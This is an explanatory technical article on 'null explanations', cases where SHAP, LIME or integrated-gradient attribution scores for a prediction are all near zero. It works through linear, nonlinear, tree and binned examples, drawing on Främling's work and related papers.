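# Null explanations: when additive feature attribution scores are all close to zero

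## Additive scores, references and null explanations

A null explanation is an explanation of a model's prediction in which every input feature gets a score of zero or close to it. The scores come from feature attribution methods, which explain one prediction at a time. The best known are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Their scores express a difference from some point of comparison, often an average, so a case close to that point tends to get small scores throughout. Changing one input can still change the prediction a lot, so small scores don't mean that the inputs are irrelevant.

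A weighted sum of four inputs is enough to produce a null explanation. The computer scientist Kary Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, tried several methods on this function:

f(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄

Each of the four inputs runs from 0 to 1. Främling built the data from every combination of values in steps of 0.05, which makes 194,481 rows and gives each input a mean of exactly 0.5. In the row where all four inputs equal 0.5, the output is 0.5, which is also the average output over all rows. Because the function is linear, SHAP's score for an input is its weight multiplied by the result of its value minus its mean, so all four scores are zero in this row.

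| Feature | Weight | Value | Mean | Score | Output as this feature alone goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The last column shows how much each feature can change the output, which the scores leave out. Moving x₁ across its range changes the output by 0.4, four times as much as x₄ can, yet both get the same score.

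### The reference and the additive form

The model, f, is any function that turns inputs into an output, whether written by hand or fitted to data. The inputs are called features, and the output for a particular case is the prediction. An attribution method compares each case with a reference. The base value is the model's prediction for the reference, or its average prediction if the reference consists of many cases. In the example, the reference is the whole data set and the base value is 0.5.

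Additive attribution methods require someone to choose a reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the common choices: a vector of zeros, the population mean, a sample of cases from the training data, or a reference made for the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. For a model that judges the sentiment of a text, *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the empty string as an example. A reference made of many cases is called a background distribution, and the method averages over it.

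SHAP's inventors supplied the form that these methods share. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a second, much simpler model g that stands in for f around one case:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ

Each z′ᵢ is a switch with two positions. At 1, feature i keeps the value it has in the case. At 0, the method treats the feature as missing, which in practice usually means putting reference values in its place. The number φᵢ is the attribution score of feature i, and φ₀ is the base value. With every switch at 0, g returns the base value. With every switch at 1, it ought to return the actual prediction, a requirement that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Written out, it says

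Σ φᵢ = f(x) − φ₀

The scores therefore add up to the gap between the prediction and the base value. SHAP meets this requirement by using Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. LIME fits a simple surrogate model near the case, and its scores have the same additive form but need not add up exactly to this gap.

A less average case shows the arithmetic at work. Let x₁ = 0.9 and x₃ = 0.2, and leave the other two features at 0.5. The prediction is 0.60. The scores are 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16 for x₁, 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.06 for x₃, and zero for x₂ and x₄. They sum to 0.10, which is the prediction minus the base value of 0.5. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models prints the base value as the model's constant term. That is zero here, and the scores would then miss the prediction by 0.5. The base value has to be the average prediction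 unless the weighted feature means happen to sum to zero.)

Scores that meet the sum requirement can all be exactly zero only if the prediction equals the base value. Otherwise, as Sarpong and Commey point out, at least one feature must get a nonzero score. Even when the two are equal, nonzero scores can cancel out. With x₁ at 0.75, x₃ at 0 and the rest at 0.5, the prediction is again 0.5, but x₁ scores 0.1 and x₃ scores −0.1.

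The four switches in g have 16 settings. In the all-0.5 case, g correctly returns 0.5 for every setting, because replacing a value of 0.5 with the reference value of 0.5 changes nothing. But g does not cover what would happen if x₁ were 1, because a switch can only replace a feature's value with its reference value, not with any other value in the feature's range.

### Importance and influence

Främling traces the problem to a common confusion between importance and influence. Importance is how far the prediction can move when a feature's value changes. Influence, which attribution scores measure, is how much the feature's current value moves the prediction compared with the reference.

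Främling uses the example of a student's weighted average grade. Each course counts in proportion to its credits, so the credits are the importance of the course. The grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measure how well the student did. Multiplying each grade by its course's weight and adding the results gives the average. According to Främling, influence appears nowhere in this calculation until someone compares the student with a group, such as everyone who took the same programme that year. Without such a group, it makes no sense to say that a course pulled this student up or down.

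The running example is a student's credit-weighted average over four courses worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 credits. Suppose the student gets 50% in every course. If we compare the student with classmates who also average 50% in every course, each course has an influence of zero. If we compare the student with a stronger group that averages 70% in every course, the influences are −0.08, −0.06, −0.04 and −0.02. The student's grades and the credits are the same in both comparisons, and changing only the grade in the four-credit course could still move the average anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70.

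(The weights can serve as importance here because all the features have the same range. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, note that features with different ranges need rescaling first. A weight of 0.4 on a feature that runs from 0 to 5 would allow a movement of 2.)

The literature's terms don't distinguish importance from effect. Lundberg and Lee say in their abstract that SHAP gives each feature an "importance value" for a particular prediction, and in their definition a page later they call the same number an "effect". Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, observed that most authors seem to use "effect", "influence", "significance" and "importance" interchangeably. In machine learning, "importance" can also mean how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature across a whole data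 set. One common way to estimate this is to shuffle the feature's values and measure how much the error grows.

The loose usage has some merit, because influence can be a decent guide to importance over a whole data set. When Främling averaged the absolute Shapley values of the running example's features over many cases and rescaled them to sum to 1, he got the original weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. But influence can be no guide to importance in a single case, which is all that a person refused a loan gets to see.

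### Where the term comes from

The term "null explanation" dates from Främling (2024), *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, which describes a software package for Contextual Importance and Utility, a rival method that reports a feature's importance separately from how favourable its present value is. In section 4.1, Främling writes that influence values can mislead for cases close to the reference. For an average case, "all SHAP values might be zero, which could be called a *null explanation*". Främling says the same holds for LIME and for contextual influence, a measure Främling derived from the rival method. Främling warns that even the most important feature might then show zero influence, which could lead the person receiving the explanation to misunderstand it. To address this, Främling offers the potential influence plot, a bar chart that also shows importance.

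Främling makes this remark briefly in a software paper and doesn't test the warning about misunderstanding on people, but lists user studies as future work. The paper's main worked example is not a null explanation. A model predicts that an 8-year-old boy on the Titanic has a 61.0% chance of survival. The average is 40.4%, so the scores add up to about 20 percentage points.

Null explanations were observed before they were named. In a 2021 comparison, Främling and colleagues argued that SHAP and LIME measure influence. They described important features with good values (large positive influence), important features with bad values (large negative influence) and unimportant features (zero influence), but not important features with middling values. A year later Främling ran into that case with the function 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ at (0.5, 0.5). Främling called the influence-based explanations there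 "in-existent" and wrote that Shapley values had "nothing to distribute". Främling also noticed that the plotting software had stretched the axis to fit the tiny sampling errors in the scores, so the chart looked like a successful explanation.

By 2023 Främling was deliberately choosing average cases because they show the difference between importance and influence most clearly. One of them came from a non-linear model, so the effect doesn't depend on the model being a weighted sum. The model approximated a function containing the term x₃², so moving x₃ from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 1, on a total range of about 3.1. In a case where x₃ was 0.59 and the prediction was close to the average, the Shapley value of x₃ averaged 0.011 over 50 runs. Främling says that all the influence-based methods gave scores close to zero for this case. That seems overstated for LIME, which gave another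 feature, x₄, a score of 0.216. Främling never specifies how close to zero a score must be to count as null.

### The same effect under other names

Few other authors use the term "null explanation", and it is easy to confuse with "globally null feature". *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature globally null, in the functional sense, when the prediction function does not depend on it anywhere. The running example has no such feature but still yields a null explanation.

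By contrast, dependence on the reference is well studied, and some of that work describes the same effect for individual features. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) considers methods that score a feature by multiplying (value − reference value) by a second factor. A feature whose value equals its reference value therefore scores zero, "even if it is the main feature contributing to the prediction". The paper calls such explanations biased to the reference value, and proves that three widely used methods for neural networks have this bias: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. For example, if an image classifier's reference is an all-black image, every black pixel scores zero, including the pixels of a black object that the classifier has correctly recognised. When every feature matches its reference value in this way,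 the explanation is null.

Sarpong and Commey show that the choice of reference alone can give a feature a score of zero. They explain the model x₁x₂ at the case (1, 1) with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the case. The two features score ½ each from the reference (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the reference (1, 0). The model and the prediction have not changed, and setting x₁ to 0 would still make the product 0, but x₁ scores 0 because it now equals its reference value.

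For tabular data, the usual reference is an average, but no choice is obviously right. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that such data rarely have a "neutral" reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) adds that different background distributions define different target Shapley values. Changing the background therefore changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, so more computation will not make results from different backgrounds agree.

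Researchers disagree about whether any of this is a defect. Främling wrote in 2022 that Shapley values "fail" to produce an explanation for the average case. Sarpong and Commey hold that dependence on the reference is correct behaviour, as long as researchers state which reference they used and don't present the result as the only possible one. Their reporting checklist includes the reference for that reason. On their view, the four zeros in the running example correctly show that nothing sets this case apart from the average. Främling's objection is strongest when an explainee wants to know what would change the prediction and sees a chart labelled "importance" with no bars.

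## When Shapley values become zero

In the running example, SHAP gives the case with average features four scores of zero. Whether an average case gets zeros depends on the shape of the model and on what the method substitutes for an absent feature, so we have to calculate the scores to find out.

### How SHAP calculates a score

To divide a joint payoff among players, the Shapley rule starts from v(S), the payoff that a group S would earn by itself. When player i joins the group, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. This can depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could join:

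φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i, and M is the number of players. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. With four players there are 24 orderings, and each player comes first in six of them, so the empty group has a weight of 1/4.

In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present. A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero, but a feature that does change v can also get zero. *Null importance* points out that a feature can raise v in some groups of features and lower it in others, so its average effect can be zero.

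Most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so v(S) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as a conditional expectation, which is the average prediction over cases that share the explained case's values for the features in S. This is hard to estimate, so they simplify it in two steps. If the features are independent, the method can keep the case's values for S, fill in the other features from the background distribution, and average the predictions. An earlier method by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko did this with samples from the training data. If the model is also linear, the method can fill in the mean of each absent feature, which reduces the background to a single point.

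These choices can produce different scores for the same case. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats them as separate methods and argues that having so many makes the uniqueness proof for Shapley values meaningless in this setting. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian et al., 2020) notes that Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm for any type of model, is defined conditionally but in practice fills in missing features from the background data. The two approaches give the same scores when the features are mutually independent.

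### Linear models

For a linear model with independent features, the joining order makes no difference. Kumar and colleagues write out the steps. Before feature i joins, its term in the sum is wᵢE[Xᵢ], the weight times the mean. Afterwards the term is wᵢxᵢ. Nothing else changes, so the marginal contribution is the same for every group, and the average is too:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

Lundberg and Lee credit this result to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. In the running example, x₁ can join eight groups of the other three features, and with x₁ = 0.5 it contributes 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 to each, whatever the other features' values. A null explanation of this model therefore requires every feature to be near its mean, and features with larger weights must be nearer. To keep all scores within 0.01 of zero, x₁ has to stay within 0.025 of its mean, while x₄ can be up to 0.1 away.

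The conditional version can break this rule when features depend on each other. Suppose that X₁ is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), that X₂ equals X₁² plus noise with mean zero, and that the model returns x₂. Take the case x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where both features equal their means. Filling in from the background gives both features a score of zero. Conditioning gives x₁ a score of −½ and x₂ a score of ½, because learning that x₁ = 0 lowers the expected value of X₂ from 1 to 0. So x₁ gets a nonzero score even though the model doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten features got nonzero conditional scores even though the model ignored them.

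### A case that equals a single reference point

Suppose now that the reference is a single point b. To get v(S), the method runs the model on what Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, call a spliced sample, which has the case's values for the features in S and b's values for the rest. When feature i joins, the splice changes in one place only, from bᵢ to xᵢ. If the model's slope in feature i never exceeds Lᵢ in size, this change can't move the output by more than Lᵢ times the distance between the two values. The score is an average of such movements, so it obeys the same limit:

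|φᵢ| ≤ Lᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

In both linear and nonlinear models, all the scores shrink towards zero as the case approaches the reference, and every score is exactly zero when the two coincide. A feature with a slope of 2 that lies 0.01 from its reference value gets a score of at most 0.02, even if moving it by a whole unit would change the output by 2.

Deep SHAP, the SHAP variant for neural networks, originally used the mean of the inputs as its only reference, so a case with average features would get a null explanation from any network. Chen and colleagues replaced the mean with a set of references, arguing that a single average is correct only for linear models.

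Decision trees behave differently because their output moves in steps. Take a tree that returns 0.2 if x₁ is below 0.6 and 0.8 otherwise, with a reference of x₁ = 0.5. At x₁ = 0.59 the score is exactly zero, although raising x₁ by another 0.01 would raise the prediction by 0.6. At x₁ = 0.6 the score jumps to 0.6. For a tree with several features, the explanation is null throughout a box around the reference, whose walls are the nearest splits. Just outside the box, a case can be very close to the reference and still have a large score. (An ensemble adds up many trees, so it usually has more splits and a smaller box.)

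### A case with average features and a background distribution

When the background contains many cases, a case with average features isn't close to most of them. Chen and colleagues prove that a case's scores against a background are the average of its scores against each member. In the running example, x₁ = 0.5 scores 0.2 against a row where x₁ is 0, and −0.2 against a row where x₁ is 1. The rows' x₁ values are on average 0.26 away from 0.5, so the bound above only limits the score of x₁ to about 0.105. The score is zero because the positive and negative scores cancel exactly, which depends on the model being linear in x₁.

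When a model is nonlinear, comparisons with different reference values need not cancel, even if the feature is at its mean. Let f(x) = x², with X standard normal. At the mean, x = 0, the prediction is 0, but the base value is the average of X², which is 1. The only feature receives the whole difference, so φ = −1. Against a single reference b, the score would be −b², which is never positive, so no positive comparisons offset the negative ones. If the method used only the mean as its reference, the score would be 0.

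The tree with one split can't produce a null explanation against an evenly spread background either. If X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, the base value is 0.44. Every case then scores −0.24 or 0.36, including the one at x₁ = 0.59 that scored exactly zero against the single reference.

For any model, the scores of the average case add up to the prediction for the average input minus the average prediction. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, notes that these two predictions generally differ when the model isn't linear. For a gently curved model with one feature, the difference is roughly −½ times the curve's second derivative times the feature's variance. For x² with a variance of 1, this gives −½ × 2 × 1 = −1, which is exact. So Främling is right that all SHAP values "might" be zero for an average case, but one can expect this only if the model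 is nearly linear over the spread of the data. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (2023) makes a similarly cautious claim that features with average values "tend to" have small influence values.

Främling's own non-linear test function shows how badly the rule can fail:

f(x) = 0.7x₁ sin(10x₁) + 0.3x₂ sin(10x₂) + x₃² + (2x₄⁴ − 1.5x₄²)

This function is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, so the Shapley value of a feature is the height of its curve at the case's value for that feature minus the curve's average height. If the features take the same grid of values as in the running example, each has a mean of 0.5. The case with all four features at their means then has exact scores of −0.38, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.17, which add up to −0.80, about a quarter of the output range.

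Främling reported scores close to zero for a different case, with feature values of 0.63, 0.63, 0.59 and 0.81. The third feature shows why the scores were small. The average of x₃² over the grid is 0.342, so the score of x₃ is zero near x₃ = 0.585, not at the mean of 0.5. At 0.59, the exact score is 0.006.

A feature can also get its highest score at a point where raising it further would not raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues use the model 2 − (x − 1)² with X standard normal, which has a base value of 0. A person with the average value, x = 0, scores 1. A person at x = 1 scores 2. The prediction peaks there, so raising x further would lower it, although the person might conclude from the score that it would help. The score is zero at about x = −0.41 and x = 2.41, where the prediction changes at a rate of about 2.8 per unit of x.

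### A prediction that equals the base value

When the prediction equals the base value, the scores can be of any size as long as they cancel out. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent with mean 0, the base value is 0. The prediction is also 0 at (1, −1), where the scores are 1 and −1, and at (10, −10), where they are 10 and −10.

Hentschel calls the set of all inputs with this prediction the prediction-neutral manifold. In the example, this set is the line x₂ = −x₁, and only the point (0, 0) on it gives a null explanation. The difference grows with the number of features, because an input has to meet only one condition for a neutral prediction, but for a null explanation of a linear model it has to meet one for every feature the model uses.

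Främling blurs this distinction when introducing the case at 0.63, 0.63, 0.59 and 0.81. Its prediction is 0.235, which Främling describes as close to the average and "therefore" likely to give low scores. The SHAP scores were low, but the prediction determines only their sum, which is about −0.08. Another case of the same function, at 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.61, has almost the same prediction, 0.24, but its exact scores are −0.38, −0.16, 0.66 and −0.20.

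A prediction equal to the base value does guarantee a null explanation in one case, which follows from an observation by Sundararajan and Najmi about the conditional version. The case arises when the method is applied directly to the rows of a data set with continuous features, and no other row shares any of the explained row's values. Any single feature value then identifies that row, so the first feature to join is credited with the whole gap between the prediction and the base value, and later features add nothing. Every feature comes first equally often, so each one's score is the gap divided by the number of features. If the gap is zero, all the scores are zero, as they would be at (1, −1). Sundararajan and Najmi regard the equal split as a flaw, since a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause it. Averaging over rows that nearly match can lessen the effect, but they see no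 clear rule for how close the match must be.

### Null explanations far from the average

A very unusual case can still get a null explanation. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent features with mean zero. If any feature is absent, the average of the product is zero, so v(S) is zero for every group except the full one, and only the last feature to join contributes anything. Each feature comes last equally often, so each gets the prediction divided by the number of features, regardless of its own value.

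With two features and the case (0, 5), the prediction is 0 × 5 = 0, and each feature's score is half of that, which is also 0. The scores don't reflect that the output would change by 5 for every unit change in x₁, or that x₂ is five standard deviations from its mean if the features have a standard deviation of 1.

The values of v show where the zeros come from. The first three rows of the table use a background of independent features with the given mean as the reference, and the last row uses a single point.

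| Model | Reference | Case | v with no features | v with x₁ only | v with x₂ only | v with both | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | Mean 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁x₂ | Mean 0 | (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | Mean 1 | (0, 5) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | Point (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows use the same model and the same case, but changing the feature means from 0 to 1 changes the scores to −3 and 2. The null explanation therefore depends on the features being centred on zero. This condition is realistic because analysts often rescale features to a mean of zero before fitting a model.

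The last row is the "exclusive or" function, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Both inputs differ from the reference, and flipping either one would change the output from 0 to 1. But x₁ contributes 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, and the same goes for x₂, so both averages are zero. The bound for a single reference point only guarantees that scores are small near the reference, so it doesn't rule out zero scores elsewhere.

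Shapley values can also all be zero in a curved model without any interaction between features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, to argue that a score of zero at one point doesn't make a feature irrelevant. Each curve averages zero, so the scores are cos(2πx₁) and sin(2πx₂). Both scores are zero at (0.25, 0), where both curves are at their steepest. Moving x₁ from 0.25 to 0 would raise the output by 1, and moving it to 0.5 would lower the output by 1. At the average point, (0, 0), x₁ has its highest possible score.

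It is unclear how often this happens with real models. *Null importance* says that cancellation can happen for causal Shapley values, which are based on interventions, but doesn't claim that it is common. In a sum of curves, every feature has to be near a zero of its own curve for all the scores to be close to zero, and this becomes less likely as the number of features grows. In a product of features centred on zero, one feature near zero is enough to shrink all the scores. Null explanations of unusual cases therefore seem most likely in models with strong interactions.

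### Integrated gradients

In integrated gradients, the score of feature i is the model's average slope in that feature along the line from reference to case, multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ. A feature at its reference value therefore scores zero however steep the slope. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. If the reference is a vector of zeros, blood sugar scores zero. For images, replacing an all-black reference with one of another colour means that pixels of that colour score zero instead of black ones. Sturmfels and colleagues add that the method's inventors intended this, because the reference stands for missing information. Averaging over many references weakens the effect. Chen and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP. Dark pixels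 got little of the credit when the reference was a single black image, but a large share when the references were 1,000 random training images. They found the same bias in integrated gradients. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, proposes averaging over observed inputs whose predictions are close to the average prediction. A pixel that matches one of these references still scores zero in that comparison, but comparisons with the others can give it a nonzero score.

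## When LIME scores become zero

LIME's scores don't have to add up to the gap between the prediction and the base value, so the results for Shapley values don't carry over. For tables of numerical data, LIME by default sorts each feature's values into a few bins. The number of bins, a setting users may never look at, can determine whether an average case gets a null explanation.

### How LIME arrives at a score

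Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, divide the procedure into four stages. LIME defines the features, generates altered copies of the case, fits a simple model to the predictions for those copies, and presents that model's coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, work out in detail what the Python package does with numerical features:

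1. LIME cuts each feature into p bins that hold equal shares of the training data.
2. To make a sample, it picks one bin per feature at random and draws a value from inside that bin. The draw comes from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.
3. It runs the model on the sample.
4. For each feature, it records a 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the case and a 0 if not.
5. It gives the sample a weight of exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of zeros and ν is the kernel width. Samples that share more bins with the case count for more.
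6. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's outputs from the ones and zeros. The coefficients are the scores.

The regression uses only the ones and zeros, not the values themselves. All cases that fall in the same bins therefore get the same scores, apart from sampling noise, even if their predictions differ.

The current Python and R packages both bin by default. The documentation of the Python package, lime, lists quartile bins and 5,000 samples as defaults, with deciles as one alternative. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, the R package's manual by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, gives the same defaults. Unlike the Python package, the R package measures closeness with Gower distance, but this hardly changes the scores in the running example. Users can turn binning off in either package with a single argument.

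### What a binned score compares

For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the scores settle at a simple value when the number of samples is large:

φⱼ = wⱼ × (mean of xⱼ in the case's bin − average of the means of the other bins)

The kernel width cancels out. (The proof leaves out the small ridge penalty that the package adds to the regression, but with 5,000 samples and the default kernel width the penalty makes almost no difference.)

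In the running example, x₁ has a weight of 0.4 and values spread evenly from 0 to 1. With three bins, 0.5 falls in the middle bin, which has a mean of 0.5. The other two bins have means of 0.167 and 0.833, which also average 0.5, so the score is exactly zero. With four bins, 0.5 is the upper edge of the second bin, and the score is 0.4 × (0.375 − 0.542), or about −0.067.

| Number of bins | Bin that contains 0.5 | Mean inside | Average mean of the other bins | Score of x₁ |
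|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 to 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.542 | −0.067 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.506 | −0.022 |

With the default four bins, x₁ can only score −0.2, −0.067, 0.067 or 0.2, so no value of x₁ gives zero. The case with all four features at 0.5 gets scores of −0.067, −0.050, −0.033 and −0.017. These keep the 4:3:2:1 ratio of the weights, which SHAP's four zeros lose. But their signs are close to arbitrary. If all four features rise to 0.51, each crosses into the next bin and every score turns positive, although the prediction rises by only 0.01. (Främling, using the R package's defaults, measured average LIME scores within 0.003 of zero for the case at 0.5, which four bins don't explain.)

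With three bins, any case with all four features between one third and two thirds gets a null explanation of four zeros, not just the average case. One case in 81 meets this condition, and the predictions for these cases range from 0.33 to 0.67.

Garreau and von Luxburg call this cancellation and demonstrate it with a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. They explained the same case 100 times with four bins and 100 times with five. The scores were clearly different from zero with four bins and all close to zero with five. They don't consider this a good property, because changing the bins alone shouldn't erase a meaningful feature. In Knab and colleagues' terms, this is a fidelity problem, meaning that the surrogate doesn't capture the model's behaviour. Their survey lists nearly 50 LIME variants, many of them aimed at fidelity, but half have no public code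 and authors often compare their variant only with standard LIME. It is hard to tell from the survey which variants would avoid cancellation.

The formula also shows how close binned LIME is to SHAP. Quantile bins hold equal shares of the data, so the average of all the bin means is roughly the feature's mean, and the score becomes

φⱼ ≈ wⱼ × p/(p − 1) × (mean of the case's bin − mean of xⱼ)

This is SHAP's formula for a linear model, with the case's value replaced by the mean of its bin and the result multiplied by p/(p − 1). As the number of bins grows, the score approaches the Shapley value, which is zero for an average case.

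### Zeros with the default four bins

Four bins avoid zeros in the running example because the features are evenly spread, but skewed features can still get scores near zero. Suppose a feature follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, as waiting times often roughly do. Its third quartile bin runs from 0.69 to 1.39, and the mean inside that bin is exactly 1. The score would be zero if LIME's samples had the same mean in each bin as the data. LIME samples from truncated normal distributions, which shift these means a little, mostly in the long top bin, so the score is about −0.09 times the feature's weight. In the other three bins it is about −1.25, −0.79 and 2.13 times the weight. The default settings would therefore give a nearly null explanation for a case with several such features near their means.

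Binning can also give a feature a large LIME score when its SHAP score is small. If the model is a sum of curves, one per feature, a feature's LIME score is its curve's average inside the case's bin minus its average outside. In Främling's non-linear test function, the curve for x₄ is −0.12 at x₄ = 0.81, close to its overall average of −0.10, so the Shapley value is small. But 0.81 lies in the top bin, from 0.75 to 1, where the curve climbs to 0.5. The curve averages 0.064 inside this bin and −0.155 outside, which gives a LIME score of 0.219, very close to the 0.216 Främling measured.

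Models that multiply centred features can give null explanations with LIME as well as with SHAP. In the earlier example of x₁x₂ at (0, 5), with standard deviations of 1, LIME's Python defaults give both features scores with a magnitude of only about 0.07. LIME compares samples inside and outside the bin of x₁. In both groups, x₂ takes positive and negative values, so the differences almost cancel. The scores aren't exactly zero because the weights favour samples with a high x₂.

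### Zeros from the kernel width

The kernel width can make a single feature's score close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this in an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), for a simplified LIME whose weights depend on the distance between values rather than the number of differing bins. Their model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features had no effect on its output. At a kernel width of 1, the scores of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the score of x₂ was about zero, while that of x₁ was still nonzero.

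As the kernel narrows, the weighted centre of the samples moves from the feature's mean towards the case. If it passes through the exact middle of the case's bin, the bin's weighted mean equals the overall weighted mean at that point. The regression then has no difference to fit, so the LIME score is zero.

Changing the kernel width can make a feature's score zero for some models, but not for a linear model under the Python package's default weights, where the width cancels out. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a kernel regression fitted to wine data, the score of at least one feature changed sign, so it must have been zero at some width in between. Very narrow kernels shrink all the scores towards zero. For a linear model, this happens because the ridge penalty dominates once most samples have almost no weight. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default width large enough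 to avoid this shrinkage.

### LIME without binning

When a user turns binning off, LIME fits the regression to the feature values themselves, and the coefficients are slopes. For a linear model, the surrogate can match the model exactly, so the slope of x₁ in the running example is 0.4 for every case. The Python package first rescales each feature by its standard deviation, which is 0.289 here. The scores are then 0.115, 0.087, 0.058 and 0.029 for every case, even the one where every feature is average, so unbinned LIME can't give this model a null explanation.

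LIME without binning gives null explanations where the model is flat. For f(x) = x² with a standard normal feature, the slope and the unbinned score are both zero at the mean. SHAP gives −1 there, and LIME with quartile bins gives roughly −1.3, because both compare the output at or near the mean with higher outputs elsewhere.

The slope LIME fits can depend on points far from the case. When a feature isn't binned, the Python package by default draws samples around the feature's mean instead of around the case, and the kernel is wide. For example, the slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, but LIME's score is 1.28 with the default kernel width for one feature. An optional setting centres the samples on the case, which raises the score to 2.

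Främling's remark that LIME also gives null explanations for average cases is therefore true only under some settings. It holds for evenly spread features with an odd number of bins, and nearly holds for some skewed features with the default four bins. It fails for the running example with four bins or no bins, at least according to the formulas.

### Binning the data before the model

Analysts also bin features themselves, for instance by grouping ages into decades. Patel (2026) measured how this affects SHAP and LIME scores in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then made six versions of the data by replacing each person's age with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. In every version, Patel explained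 the same model's predictions for the same 120 people. LIME's own binning was turned off because it would have binned age even in the original data.

Both methods use random sampling, so scores move a little when someone simply repeats the calculation. Patel therefore divided the typical change in the score for age by the typical change between two runs on the original data. (The raw changes aren't comparable between the methods, because the SHAP scores are in units of probability and the LIME scores are slopes.)

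| Bins for age | Change in SHAP score | Relative to repeat runs | Change in LIME score | Relative to repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal shares | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal shares | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal shares | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

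SHAP's score for age moved by more than the noise in all six versions, and LIME's did so in only two. A ratio below 1 doesn't mean binning had no effect on LIME, because Patel compared the binned and original data using the same random draws. The model's behaviour hardly changed. At most 5.8% of the 120 people got a different predicted class, and the order of the features by size of score stayed almost the same.

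Patel proves that Kernel SHAP treats a binned input exactly as if both the case and the background had binned values. Binning can therefore produce new zeros. With three bins of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 gets an age of 29.2. When SHAP compares a 25-year-old with a 40-year-old from the background, both ages become 29.2, so age scores zero in that comparison. If the whole background were under 41, age would score zero for everyone under 41, however the model uses age.

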